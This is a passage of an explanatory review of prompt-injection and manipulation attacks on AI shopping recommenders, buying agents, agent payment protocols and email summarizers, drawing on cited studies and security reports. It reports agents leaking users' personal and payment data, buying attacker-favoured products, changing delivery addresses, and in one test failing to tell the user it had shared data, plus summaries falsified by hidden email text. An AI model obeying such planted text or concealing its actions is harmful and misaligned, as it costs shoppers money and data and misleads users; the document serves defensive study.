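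The fixed command lost the most because it diluted the listing's product description, making the listing a weaker match for the shopper's question. The argument-style text did slightly better end to end because it repeated the question's wording, and the retriever ranked the listing higher for that overlap.

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overstated the threat. Their results support this for commands, but less so for the other attacks. For listings that started in sixth place, average success was about 33% under both protocols, but argument-style text succeeded 56% of the time with a frozen context and 70% end to end. A seller who is already close to being recommended may therefore gain more than the frozen tests suggested.

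Retrieval also cannot explain why the gradient-tuned strings failed, because they hardly ever worked with a frozen context either. Even when the researchers skipped the reranker and gave all ten listings directly to the generator, the 2024 method got its product into the top three in at most 14% of cases. They had halved the number of search rounds to save computing time, but on a sample of queries, more rounds mostly brought no improvement.

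Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, offer a likelier explanation, which is that these strings work poorly with a prompt they were not tuned on. The title refers to generative engine optimization, the practice of editing content so that AI systems show it more prominently. They measured how far a product climbed as a share of the longest possible climb:

gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of products − 1)

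One set of gradient-tuned texts had a gain of 0.25 under its developers' own test script, but only 0.05 under a common protocol with shuffled lists. In a list of ten, the gain fell from more than two places to about half a place. The six best kinds of ordinary rewriting had gains of 0.08 to 0.13, although the model that wrote them had no access to the ranking system. The strongest attack, which tried out many texts on the ranking system itself, moved 24% of products into first place. These tests left out retrieval, but like those of Yin and colleagues, they showed that fluent text, which any seller can write, works better than gibberish.

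Neither study gives a success rate for a particular shop. Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B partly because it was known to be vulnerable, and their pipeline used only titles and bullet points. A real recommender may also use ratings, sales figures and brand reputation, which are harder for a seller to fake.

### What Tenable showed about Rufus

Tenable's *Amazon Rufus AI* describes a test of a real recommender, with screenshots from September 2024. The security company got Rufus to suggest Pepsi as a healthier alternative to Coca-Cola, reveal its system prompt, and explain how a teenager could buy alcohol.

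Tenable's testers typed these prompts themselves, so this was direct injection, and only they saw the advice about Pepsi. Tenable warned that a third party could influence Rufus through product descriptions and customer reviews, both of which the assistant reads. Tenable did not test this by planting text, because doing so could have harmed real customers and would have broken Amazon's user agreement. The test makes an attack through a listing more plausible, but it does not show whether Rufus would retrieve planted text or give it the same weight as a message from the shopper.

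Tenable reported the problem to Amazon on 20 August 2024. According to Tenable's timeline, Amazon acknowledged it and said it had already found the issue internally, but had not fixed it by the time Tenable published. The report covered typed prompts, so Amazon's reply does not show whether a seller could do the same through a listing.

### Where marketing ends and injection begins

A seller can influence a recommender with a false claim, a persuasive claim or a command addressed to the model. Only the command is clearly prompt injection. A false claim gives the model bad evidence, but the model is still carrying out the shopper's request. *SafeGEO* (2026) makes a similar distinction by testing instructions to AI assistants separately from unsupported claims, borrowed authority and missing caveats. Yin and colleagues call all seven of their attacks prompt injection, even though some of the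 most effective texts rely largely on persuasion.

False claims on web pages can strongly influence AI recommendations. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, replaced real products with invented ones in the web pages that 12 models read. Altering one page led the models to recommend the fake product in up to 27% of cases, and altering the top three pages raised this to 73.8%. Reasoning before answering did not help, and the models often invented evidence of popularity to justify recommending the fake. In a single run described in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave a business at most an honourable mention when its page praised it in broad terms, but ranked it first when the page made specific claims that looked like evidence.

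Persuasive claims are harder to judge, because they may be true. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such claims are worth to a seller. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one marketing sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it no more than half the time. The sentence's value is the price premium at that point.

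Six of the sentences or framings tested won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increases they could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The strongest would let a seller charge about $121 for headphones that otherwise cost $100 before the model lost its preference. This preference may be rational, since a product that thousands of people have bought may well be better than an unknown one, but a model that sees only the listing cannot check whether a claimed sales figure is true.

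Injected commands can have the opposite of the intended effect. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave several models 40 documents about wireless earbuds. Four of the documents were about a lesser-known brand, and Paeng altered one of those four. The table shows how often the models included the brand's earbuds in their top two recommendations.

| Model | Original documents | Persuasive wording added | Command added |
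|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% |

The two larger Claude models penalized the brand for the command without mentioning it to the user. When Paeng combined the command with persuasion and padding, Opus never recommended the earbuds in 50 trials. Opus still recommended them 28% of the time when Paeng replaced the altered document with one about another brand, so the command hurt the brand more than losing the document did. Paeng attributes the difference between the Claude and GPT models to their safety training, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

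If a command in one document makes a model less likely to recommend a brand, a competitor could sabotage the brand by planting the command there. Paeng raises this possibility but did not test it on a live service. Customer reviews would be an obvious place to plant the command. The sabotage would not work on a recommender that ignored the command and judged the product on everything else.

Platforms can reasonably ban commands to AI systems, because an honest listing does not need them. Persuasive writing is much harder to police. Nimase and colleagues asked a language model whether each description contained text meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. At a threshold that flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the model caught every text from two of the three gradient methods, but only 10% of the texts from one effective style of rewriting. A stricter threshold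 would flag more descriptions from honest sellers, because those are also written to sell.

### Search-engine optimization in a new place

Much of the manipulation of AI recommendations resembles sellers' decades-old attempts to influence search engines. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, compares hidden prompts to the old trick of putting white text on a white background, where search engines could read it but visitors could not. Kumar and Lakkaraju also compare their method to search-engine optimization and describe a vendor's use of it as "not malicious in intent". On this view, platforms need rules against spam and people to enforce them, as search engines did. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, Google has already said that its spam policies cover AI-generated answers.

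The same article argues that manipulating an AI system differs from manipulating a search engine because the user may see only the final answer. Someone using a search engine could open a page, notice that it was stuffed with keywords and go back to the results. An AI recommender leaves the odd text out of its answer but is still influenced by it. It can also give its own reasons for a recommendation, as Llama-2 did when it was asked for an affordable coffee machine and described a $199 one as relatively inexpensive.

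How much worse this is depends on whether the shopper opens the listing. Those who do will see the price and may see the strange text, unless the seller has hidden it. A shopper who relies on the assistant's answer has little chance of noticing the manipulation, especially if the false claim is plausible. If many sellers manipulate their listings, they may all end up worse off. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which recommendation rates fell for every product as such attacks spread.

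### Threat model for a recommender

The experiments in this section put the manipulative text in listings or web pages rather than in customer reviews. Evidence on manipulation by reviewers is more limited and comes mainly from Kaya and colleagues' study of shop chatbots.

| Question | Seller | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text? | A merchant, or someone the merchant hires | A customer, or a competitor posing as one |
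| Where does it enter? | The title, description or images of the merchant's own listing, or the merchant's website if the assistant searches the web | The reviews of any product, including a competitor's |
| What can the assistant reach? | The catalogue, web pages and the shopper's question, and sometimes the shopper's preferences | The same, if the system passes reviews to the model |
| What can it do? | Rank and describe products, but not buy them | The same |
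| Who loses? | Shoppers who choose a worse or more expensive product, and honest competitors | The seller of a product that the review pushes down, and shoppers who would have preferred it |

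## Attacks on AI agents that shop and pay for a user

Unlike a recommender, a buying agent can put a product in the cart, fill in an address and pay, so text that misleads it can cost money before anyone checks its work.

Many buying agents use a shop's website much as a person does. The agent looks at a page, chooses an action such as a click, and looks at the page that results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write each step as

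aₜ = A(hₜ), where hₜ = {x, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ}

A is the agent and aₜ is the action it takes at step t. The history hₜ contains the user's request x, every page the agent has observed (o) and every action it has taken (a). Because the history contains text written by strangers as well as the user's request, a review the agent reads while comparing jackets can still affect what it does at checkout.

Strangers' text can enter or take effect at every stage of a purchase:

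- During the search, the agent reads titles and descriptions written by sellers and, if it searches the wider web, pages that anyone can publish.
- During the comparison, it reads customer reviews and ratings and looks at product images.
- With a product in the cart, it may look for a discount code on a coupon site or follow a link from a review.
- At checkout, it mostly sees the shop's own forms, but it may act on something it read earlier, such as a false notice about delivery.
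- For a return, it may go back to the seller's product page to look for instructions.

### StakeBench and its 12 harms

Wang and colleagues built StakeBench, a set of tests that sorts attacks by who they harm. The tests run on OneStopMarket, a functional simulated shop with search, reviews, checkout and order management. All accounts and payments are fake. The attacker can do only what an ordinary seller or reviewer could, such as post a review, choose its rating or edit product details, and cannot change the shop's code, the agent's system prompt or the browser. All the indirect attacks in the main test use reviews.

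The researchers wrote 22 attack templates, 13 indirect and 9 direct, and adapted each one to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of four agents, or 3,168 attacked runs in total. To make the four agents, they paired each of two systems, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. NanoBrowser is a browser extension with separate modules for planning and navigation, while BrowserUse runs a single agent in a loop.

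| Agent system and model | Indirect attack succeeded | User's task disrupted (indirect) | Erratic behaviour (indirect) | Direct attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 3.85% | 79.01% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 9.83% | 85.80% |
| BrowserUse, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 4.91% | 92.28% |
| BrowserUse, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 28.85% | 76.85% |

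The direct attacks put the attacker's text into the user's own request and are included for comparison. The indirect attacks are closer to what a shopper would face. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised their success rate by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser but by less than one point on BrowserUse. It is therefore hard to judge how safe a buying agent is from its model alone.

GPT-5 also judged whether each attack had succeeded, which could have favoured the agents that ran on GPT-5. Human annotators checked half of the runs and agreed with 91% of its labels for attack success. That is accurate enough to compare the four agents broadly, but judging errors could explain small differences between them.

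The next table shows how often the indirect attacks caused each of the 12 harms. The ranges cover both agent systems and, for some harms, two attack texts. For the user and seller harms and the endless loop, the low and high figures in each range come from 36 runs each.

| Harm | Success with GPT-5 | Success with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| User: agent posts order or payment data publicly | 0–3% | 11–53% |
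| User: agent posts personal details publicly | 0% | 28–44% |
| User: agent buys the attacker's preferred product | 83–100% | 53–75% |
| User: agent changes the order, such as the delivery address | 0–89% | 83–86% |
| Seller: agent gives a biased assessment of a product | 100% | 75–94% |
| Seller: agent posts a bad rating or review | 6–39% | 58–61% |
| Seller: agent cancels the purchase | 56–97% | 64–86% |
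| Seller: agent places duplicate orders | 0–67% | 14–75% |
| Platform: agent obeys a false claim of authority | 36–49% | 55–69% |
| Platform: agent acts without authorization | 35–48% | 53–67% |
| Platform: agent skips normal steps | 8–14% | 31–54% |
| Platform: agent gets stuck in a loop | 58% | 44–61% |

The first three platform harms come from the same runs as the user and seller harms, which Wang and colleagues labelled a second time according to how the attack had worked. They report that nearly every successful attack also harms the platform, but this follows from their definitions, which assign at least one platform harm to every indirect attack on a user or seller. The user and seller figures are more informative, although the division between them is a little arbitrary, since a user would also have to pay for duplicate orders.

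Wang and colleagues conclude that no harm was reliably resisted across the agents they tested. However, GPT-5 leaked order data or personal details in only one of 144 runs, although it bought the attacker's preferred product in 130 of 144.

The users' requests partly explain this gap. In one set of purchase tests, the user explicitly allowed the agent to buy a different product if the reviews recommended one, so an agent that bought the product praised in a planted review was following the user's request based on false evidence. In some of the cancellation tests, the user had also let the reviews decide whether to buy or cancel. No user had asked the agent to post a home address in a public review. The high rates for purchases and cancellations therefore show how easily a false review can steer an agent that has been told to rely on reviews, but they don't show that the agent would buy anything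 a stranger told it to.

Wang and colleagues argue that people do delegate in this way. They adjusted the wording of the requests only in a clean copy of the shop, without looking at the attack results. They also tested how much the wording matters. One purchase attack succeeded 78% of the time with the full request, 66% when they removed the user's permission to pay with saved details, and 61% when they removed the time pressure.

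### When the attack succeeds and the order goes through

For each indirect attack, the judge recorded separately whether the attacker had reached the goal and whether the user's own task had been disrupted. This gives four outcomes:

- In "robust behaviour", the attack fails and the task succeeds. The agent ignores the planted review and buys what the user wanted.
- In "stealthy parasitism", the attack and the task both succeed. The agent buys the right product but also posts the user's address where strangers can read it.
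- In "misaligned disruption", both fail. A review tells the agent to place three separate orders, and it places two.
- In "compounded failure", the attack succeeds and disrupts the task. The agent places all three orders.

Stealthy parasitism, in which the attack succeeds and the agent still completes the user's task, is the hardest to notice because the user gets a confirmation for the product they asked for. Subtracting the published rate of task disruption from the published rate of attack success gives a rough minimum for how often this happened. On both agent systems, attacks on users succeeded in about 50% of runs and the task was disrupted in about 19%, so at least 31% of runs combined a successful attack with a completed task. For attacks on sellers, the minimum was 25% on NanoBrowser and 18% on BrowserUse.

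Changing a delivery address is theft of this kind. With Gemini on NanoBrowser, one such attack succeeded in 83% of runs, and the judge never recorded a disrupted task. That assessment is too lenient, because the parcel would go to someone else. But a check that covers only whether the agent bought the right item would make the same mistake, and the user might not notice the theft until the parcel failed to arrive.

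Agents sometimes fail without any attack, so Wang and colleagues repeated 60 of the cases in a shop without planted text. The attacks raised the rate of disrupted tasks by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the agent. The attacks therefore probably caused most of the disruption in the main test.

### Similarity, timing and images

The purchase attack succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser when the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted. Success fell to 31% and 28% when the product was in a different category. When the planted text asked for something other than a purchase, BrowserUse followed it in 6% of runs and NanoBrowser in 28%. NanoBrowser also failed to complete the user's task in almost half of those runs.

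The attack is more useful to a competing seller than to a vandal, because the seller needs only a small change to the agent's plan. If a seller's injected text tells the agent to buy their jacket instead of another one, the agent can easily mistake it for good shopping advice.

The point at which the agent met the text also mattered. Wang and colleagues started BrowserUse at four different points in the same purchase task. When it had to begin at the shop's homepage, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs. When it began at the planted text itself, the attack succeeded in 97.2%. From the records of the runs, the researchers think that agents starting at the homepage often failed before they reached the text. If that is right, the overall success rate is the chance of reaching the text multiplied by the chance of following it:

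0.708 ≈ 0.73 × 0.972

The agent would then have reached the text in about 73% of the full runs. Wang and colleagues infer that a more capable agent would get lost less often, so attacks on it would succeed more often. That holds only if better agents are just as likely to follow the text once they have read it. OpenAI and Google have both released newer models since these tests, and these may differ both in how often they get lost and in how often they follow the text after reading it.

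The researchers also tested whether agents compare a review's text with its star rating. They gave a review meant to make the agent cancel a purchase a rating that contradicted its text. The attack's success rate fell from 56% to 19% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86% with Gemini. Such a comparison offers little defence, because an attacker can choose a rating that matches the review.

Altered product images can also steer an agent. In a small test with BrowserUse and GPT-5, the agent had to choose between packs of 8, 12 and 15 cans of Diet Pepsi. The researchers added false promotional badges to the picture of the 15-pack and changed nothing else on the page. The agent chose that pack in 10% of 30 runs before the change and 77% after it. When they also gave the pack a low rating, the figure dropped to 23%, still above the original rate. The badges are closer to false claims than to injected commands,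 but the result for the shopper is the same. A shop that scans only the text of its listings would miss them.

### F-Secure's phishing test

The security company F-Secure tested whether a review could make a shopping agent give away personal data. Laura Kankaala, its head of threat intelligence, built the agent and an imitation marketplace. Kankaala writes in *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?* that the agent's memory held the user's name, address, birth date, card details and the last four digits of a Social Security number. She asked the agent to buy a spring coat with good reviews at the lowest price and to do everything automatically.

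One review offered a discount code on another website, a phishing site Kankaala had also built. In 12 of 100 runs, the agent opened the site and filled in its form, which asked for a name, date of birth and Social Security number. In the other 88, it ignored the offer or made up a discount code. After a leak, the agent almost never told the user that it had shared anything. It usually reported only that the code could not be found or did not work.

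The agent did not seem to follow crude commands to ignore its instructions. The discount offer worked better because it fitted the task of finding a good deal. Similarly, StakeBench's attacks worked better when the attacker's product resembled the one the user wanted.

A company that sells security software ran this demonstration, and the 12% rate applies only to Kankaala's own agent. She gave it a vague system prompt and a cheap model, Claude Haiku, because she guessed that companies will save money in the same way. The test does show that a harmful purchase is not the only risk, since the user could have received the right coat at the right price and still have lost the data needed for identity theft.

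### Who signs what when an agent pays

Payment systems generally assume that a person clicks "buy" on a website they trust. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists questions that arise when an agent makes the purchase instead, such as whether the user authorized it and who is responsible if it was a mistake. Google announced the protocol, known as AP2, in September 2025 to help answer these questions, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is now continuing the work.

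In January 2026, Google also presented the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common language for agents and shops to exchange information about products, carts and orders. AP2 works inside a protocol like UCP and adds proof of what the user has authorized, in the form of digitally signed records called mandates. A digital signature shows which key signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since.

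The first version of AP2 had three mandates, for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. The intent mandate could set a price limit, according to *Agents of Commerce*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the three mandates with two. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the shop. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the means of payment, and goes to the companies that handle the money.

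The protocol also requires a "trusted surface", a screen where the user sees the mandates and approves them. It must run on ordinary code and not on a language model, so that injected text cannot talk it into anything. When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the goods and the price.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate for that cart.
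3. The trusted surface shows both to the user, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. It then signs them with the user's key or with a key that belongs to the agent's provider.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the cart.
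6. The shop's payment processor checks the Payment Mandate and handles the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed record. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. A thief therefore cannot take the user's approval for one cart and attach it to another. UCP also requires the checkout mandate to include the shop's authorization, so the mandate's signature covers the shop's signature too.

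If the user wants the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, the trusted surface signs "open" mandates. These contain limits instead of a finished cart. The limits can include a maximum amount, permitted shops, acceptable products with quantities, and a range of dates. The mandates also include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The shop checks whether the cart meets the purchase limits, and the credential provider checks the payment limits.

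The shop's signature proves that it offered these goods at this price. The signature from the trusted surface proves that the user approved a particular cart or set of limits, if the surface showed them correctly. The agent's signature proves that the holder of its key put together this purchase. In a dispute, these records can show who agreed to what, but not why the agent chose one product over another.

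### A €95 jacket with valid signatures

Suppose a user allows an agent to spend up to €100 on a jacket while they are at work. The best match costs €80. Another seller offers a €95 jacket and has added text to its listing that makes the agent prefer that jacket. The agent puts the €95 jacket in the cart and signs the closed mandates.

Every check passes. The shop's signature is valid because it does sell the jacket for €95, the agent used the right key, and the price is below the €100 limit the user approved. The checks show that the agent was allowed to buy this jacket, but they cannot detect that it chose the jacket for a bad reason. The user pays €15 more for something they want less, and the honest seller loses a sale.

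A stricter mandate that listed only the €80 jacket could prevent this, because the shop would have to reject the other one. But then the user would already have chosen the jacket, which was supposed to be the agent's job. If the mandate lists several jackets, the agent has to draft that list, and it may already have read the hostile listing by then. The user could still remove the €95 jacket from the list on the trusted surface, but would need a reason to object to it. Being present at checkout helps in the same limited way, since a user who had planned to spend up to €100 may well approve a nice jacket for €95.

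AP2's documentation "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The threats it lists include an injection that makes the agent choose a malicious or poor product. Its proposed answer is to use the limits in the mandate to cap the worst possible loss. These limits are meant to restrict how much a manipulated agent can spend, while AP2 leaves the quality of the agent's choices for others to address.

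A mandate's spending limit caps the user's total loss only if the agent cannot buy with the same mandate more than once. A manipulated agent might try to buy three €95 jackets with one €100 mandate, spending €285 in total. The protocol forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. The documentation also requires that these receipts be protected against tampering by the agent's language model, and suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent signs it. Credential providers and payment networks may also reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol does not require them to. For repeated purchases, a user can set a total budget, which requires someone to track what the agent has already spent.

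Mandates also don't protect data that an agent sends outside a payment. In F-Secure's test, the agent typed the user's details into a website form. No credential provider would have seen this, because it was not a payment.

### "Whispers of Wealth"

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested prompt injection against a shopping system that uses AP2. They built the system from four agents, one each for shopping, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The user was present and asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

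In the first attack, called Branded Whisper, a merchant hides instructions in a product description to make the shopping agent rank that product first. Without the attack, the system showed suitable shoes in ten trials. With it, the merchant's product came first in all ten. In six, the ranking clearly went against something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so it is less certain that the hidden text caused the ranking.

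The second attack, Vault Whisper, is a direct injection in which a dishonest user asks the system for other customers' data. The attack exposed another account's data in two of ten trials, and in three more the system went part of the way towards retrieving it. In a typical failure, the system accepted a user's claim to be someone else and looked up that person's data without checking the claim.

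Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Ten successes are compatible with a true rate of about 70%, and two successes with anything from about 3% to 56%. The researchers used a single shopping request and their own system, so the results may not carry over to commercial products. For the first attack, they counted how often the product ranked first but didn't measure how often a person would have approved the cart after looking at it.

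As in the jacket example, the mandates would remain valid under Branded Whisper, and AP2 does not guarantee anything about rankings. Vault Whisper has more to do with how the researchers' system handled identity, because that system let a language model decide whose data to retrieve. Debi and colleagues recommend moving such checks from the model to separate controls.

They had tested the older design with its three mandates. Version 0.2 requires all validation to happen in ordinary code, even where a party uses a language model for other work. It also makes the credential provider responsible for checking whether an agent may use a given payment credential. A system that followed these rules should not give a stranger someone's card because the stranger claimed to own it. It could still leak an address or an order history if the developer gave the model access to them without a similar check.

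### Hidden gift cards and false returns

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described two ways criminals might use UCP agents to commit retail fraud. The team developed both scenarios with the help of language models and reports no test of either, so they are hypotheses. A later section, "What attackers have been observed doing", covers text on live websites that was meant to force purchases.

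In the first scenario, a criminal sets up a website that claims to collect discount codes. An agent visits it shortly before checkout and reads a hidden instruction to add a $100 gift card to the cart, with the criminal as the recipient. The user sees only the total, assumes the extra $100 is tax or fees, and approves it. When the charge appears on a bank statement, the user blames the agent, but the shop bears the cost of the reversed payment and its reputation suffers.

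Unit 42 acknowledges that the scenario depends on a poorly designed approval screen. Under AP2 version 0.2, the trusted surface has to show the contents of the mandate, so a good one would list the gift card. If the user is absent, a list of acceptable products would also stop the fraud, because the shop must reject a cart that contains anything extra. A price limit alone would not stop it, since an €80 jacket and a €20 gift card fit within a €100 limit.

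In the second scenario, a criminal lists a cheap product and hides an instruction on its page. When the buyer's agent reads the page to find out how to return the product, it encounters the instruction to skip the check on the returned goods and request an immediate refund with a false tracking number. Unit 42 imagines organized groups sending 10,000 such requests in an hour.

A false refund request would work only if the shop paid refunds without confirming that the goods were on their way back. Injected text can make an agent send such a request, but it cannot change the rules on the shop's server. AP2's two mandates do not help, since they authorize only purchases and payments. Shops already have to deal with dishonest customers who send false refund requests themselves, but agents might make this fraud faster and harder to attribute.

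### Threat model for a buying agent

The two main groups of attackers are people who post text on the marketplace and people who run other websites that the agent visits. The Vault Whisper attack involves a third kind of attacker, a dishonest user of the agent who tries to access other customers' data.

| Question | Seller or reviewer on the marketplace | Owner of another website |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text? | Anyone who can list a product or post a review | Anyone who can publish a page, such as a site for discount codes |
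| Where does it enter? | Titles, descriptions, images, ratings and reviews | Search results, coupon pages and links that the agent follows |
| What can the assistant reach? | The user's shop account, saved address, means of payment and past orders | The same, and anything else in the agent's memory |
| What can it do? | Buy the wrong product, change or cancel an order, order twice, post reviews | Enter the user's data in a form, or add products to the cart |
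| Who loses? | The user, and honest sellers who lose sales or get false reviews | The user, and the shop if it has to refund the purchase |

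## Emails that falsify an AI summary or mislead an AI spam filter

Some email software uses a language model only to summarize messages or to decide which ones are spam. In the simplest version, the model has no tools, so it cannot send mail, open a file or pay anyone. An attacker who controls the model's output can still do harm, because users and mail systems act on it.

### What the reader sees and what the model receives

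Most formatted emails use HTML, the code behind web pages, which the mail program turns into the text, colours and pictures on the screen. The code can also contain text that is never displayed. Daniel Rapp of Proofpoint, a security company, told IEEE Spectrum that the email standard provides for headers, plain text and HTML, and that users do not see all of it. If a program passes the underlying text to a model, the model may receive a different message from the one the user sees.

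According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email security company Barracuda often saw attackers hide instructions in four ways:

- comments in the HTML code, which mail programs do not display
- text that the email's styling makes invisible
- encoded data, which looks like a meaningless string of characters
- zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen

Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that whether the hidden text reaches the model depends on how the software extracts and prepares the email. A comment in the email's code would not reach a summarizer that received only the text on the screen.

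Invisible characters also have legitimate uses, so their presence in an email does not prove an attack. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales contain some, and Microsoft (2026) found that these emojis triggered a simple rule it had written to detect hidden text in emails.

### A false security alert from Gemini

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes an attack on the email summaries that Google's Gemini writes in Gmail. An unnamed researcher had submitted the attack to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI products.

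The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that contains hidden text. When the recipient opens it and asks for a summary, Gemini also reads the hidden text and ends the summary with a warning that someone has compromised the user's Gmail password, along with a phone number to call. Anyone who calls reaches the attacker, who can then ask for the password. The email needs no link or attachment, so it contains little that a spam filter would flag.

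The hidden text was written as an order from an administrator, and Figueroa believes that this made Gemini give it a higher priority. This is plausible, since Ye and colleagues found that wording can make a model mistake the role of a text. But Figueroa did not report a test without the administrator framing, or how often the attack worked. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate, because an attacker could send the email in bulk but would still need recipients to request a summary and act on it. A journalist at Startup Daily also got Gemini to put a link to a phishing site in its warning.

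TechBriefly (2025) reported that Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of anyone using this attack in the wild. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) adds that Google had updated its models to recognize such prompts and block phishing links. Blocking links could stop the journalist's version, but not a false alert with a phone number. To stop that version, Google depends on the model ignoring the hidden text or on the software removing it first. The demonstration is more than a year old and does not show how Gemini behaves now.

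### A false invoice amount

Some users would find it odd for an email summary to end with a security alert, but they are less likely to notice a wrong number in an otherwise normal summary. In August 2026, Ben Gibney of the security company Forcepoint published a test of this kind of attack, *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. The test used a summarizer built for the purpose inside Outlook, Microsoft's mail program. A script merged each email's headers and body into one string and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The system prompt contained only an instruction to summarize the email.

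Gibney used two invoice emails that looked almost the same in Outlook. One also contained hidden text with a different amount and date, and an instruction not to mention the hidden text. The reader saw 537 characters of this email, while the model received 1,009, including 472 of hidden text.

Gibney decided in advance what would count as success, then ran each email through the summarizer ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false date and the false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. None gave the real deadline or mentioned the hidden text. All ten summaries of the unaltered email gave the real deadline and none of the false details.

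Gibney's result of ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds because he set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. At that setting, the same email should produce nearly the same summary every time, so the ten runs are closer to one observation than to ten. The test also used only one message and one model, and Gibney deliberately left out the usual safeguards. He expects other models to behave similarly without them, but that needs testing, since Kaya and colleagues found that some attacks on a shop chatbot always worked on one company's models and almost never on another's.

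Gibney's test combined invisible text with a command, so it could not show whether the attack needed both. Forcepoint examined this in a second study, described in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026). The researchers forged earlier messages in an email thread and wrote nothing that looked like a command. In six test emails, they left the forged messages in plain view, placed them below a long stretch of blank lines, or hid them with styling. The forged messages could change the summary even when they were in plain view. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report on the study, adds that it consisted of 60 runs and that false amounts and dates appeared in the summaries.

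Forcepoint calls this indirect prompt injection too, but it is closer to a false claim in a product listing. Removing hidden text would not stop the attack when the forgery is visible, and training a model to ignore commands in emails would not help because the forgery contains no command. The software would have to check whether the earlier messages really exist, for instance by searching the user's mailbox. A careful person might also believe a visible forgery, so the summarizer is not the only weak point.

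### A phishing email for two readers

Gibney's emails stayed in a test environment. On 7 October 2026, Barracuda reported that it had analysed a real phishing campaign aimed at both recipients and their AI assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email Barracuda examined looked like internal correspondence. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, and the message came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that rely on the sender's reputation.

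The email had a password-protected attachment meant for the human reader, and the message included the password. Security software often cannot inspect such a file, and opening it would lead to malware or stolen login details. The email also contained hidden instructions for the assistant that could make it describe the message as legitimate or urgent. Someone who had overlooked or ignored the email might then go back and open it because of the summary.

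Barracuda also gave an example of a separate email that contained an invoice. It included hidden instructions for the summarizing model to list a change to a vendor's payment details as a priority action. An employee who followed the false summary could send the next payment to the attacker. The model would not need access to the company's bank account, because the employee would make the change. A company can prevent the loss by calling the vendor on a known number before changing payment details, as many already do to guard against ordinary invoice fraud.

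Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine's report does not name an assistant that obeyed the hidden text or a company that lost money. The emails show that attackers are trying this, but not that it works. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells email security, so it has no obvious reason to play the threat down. But victims may be hard to count, since an employee who pays the wrong account may never learn that a summary was false.

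### Why people may trust the summary more than the email

If the false Gmail alert had appeared in the body of an email from a stranger, many people would have recognized it as phishing. In the summary, it seemed to come from Google's own assistant. The security company Permiso describes the problem as "AI output inherits trust the email didn't earn". It argues that users find the same suspicious message more credible in a neat summary panel than in the raw text of an email.

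Permiso tested Microsoft's Copilot in three places: Outlook's summaries, the Copilot pane in Outlook, and Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. Mynavi News' *Copilotにフィッシング攻撃のリスクが判明、AIがだまされる時代に* (2026) reports that Copilot sometimes ignored or refused the planted instructions, and that the Teams version was the most susceptible. The same email can therefore fail in one version of Copilot and work in another.

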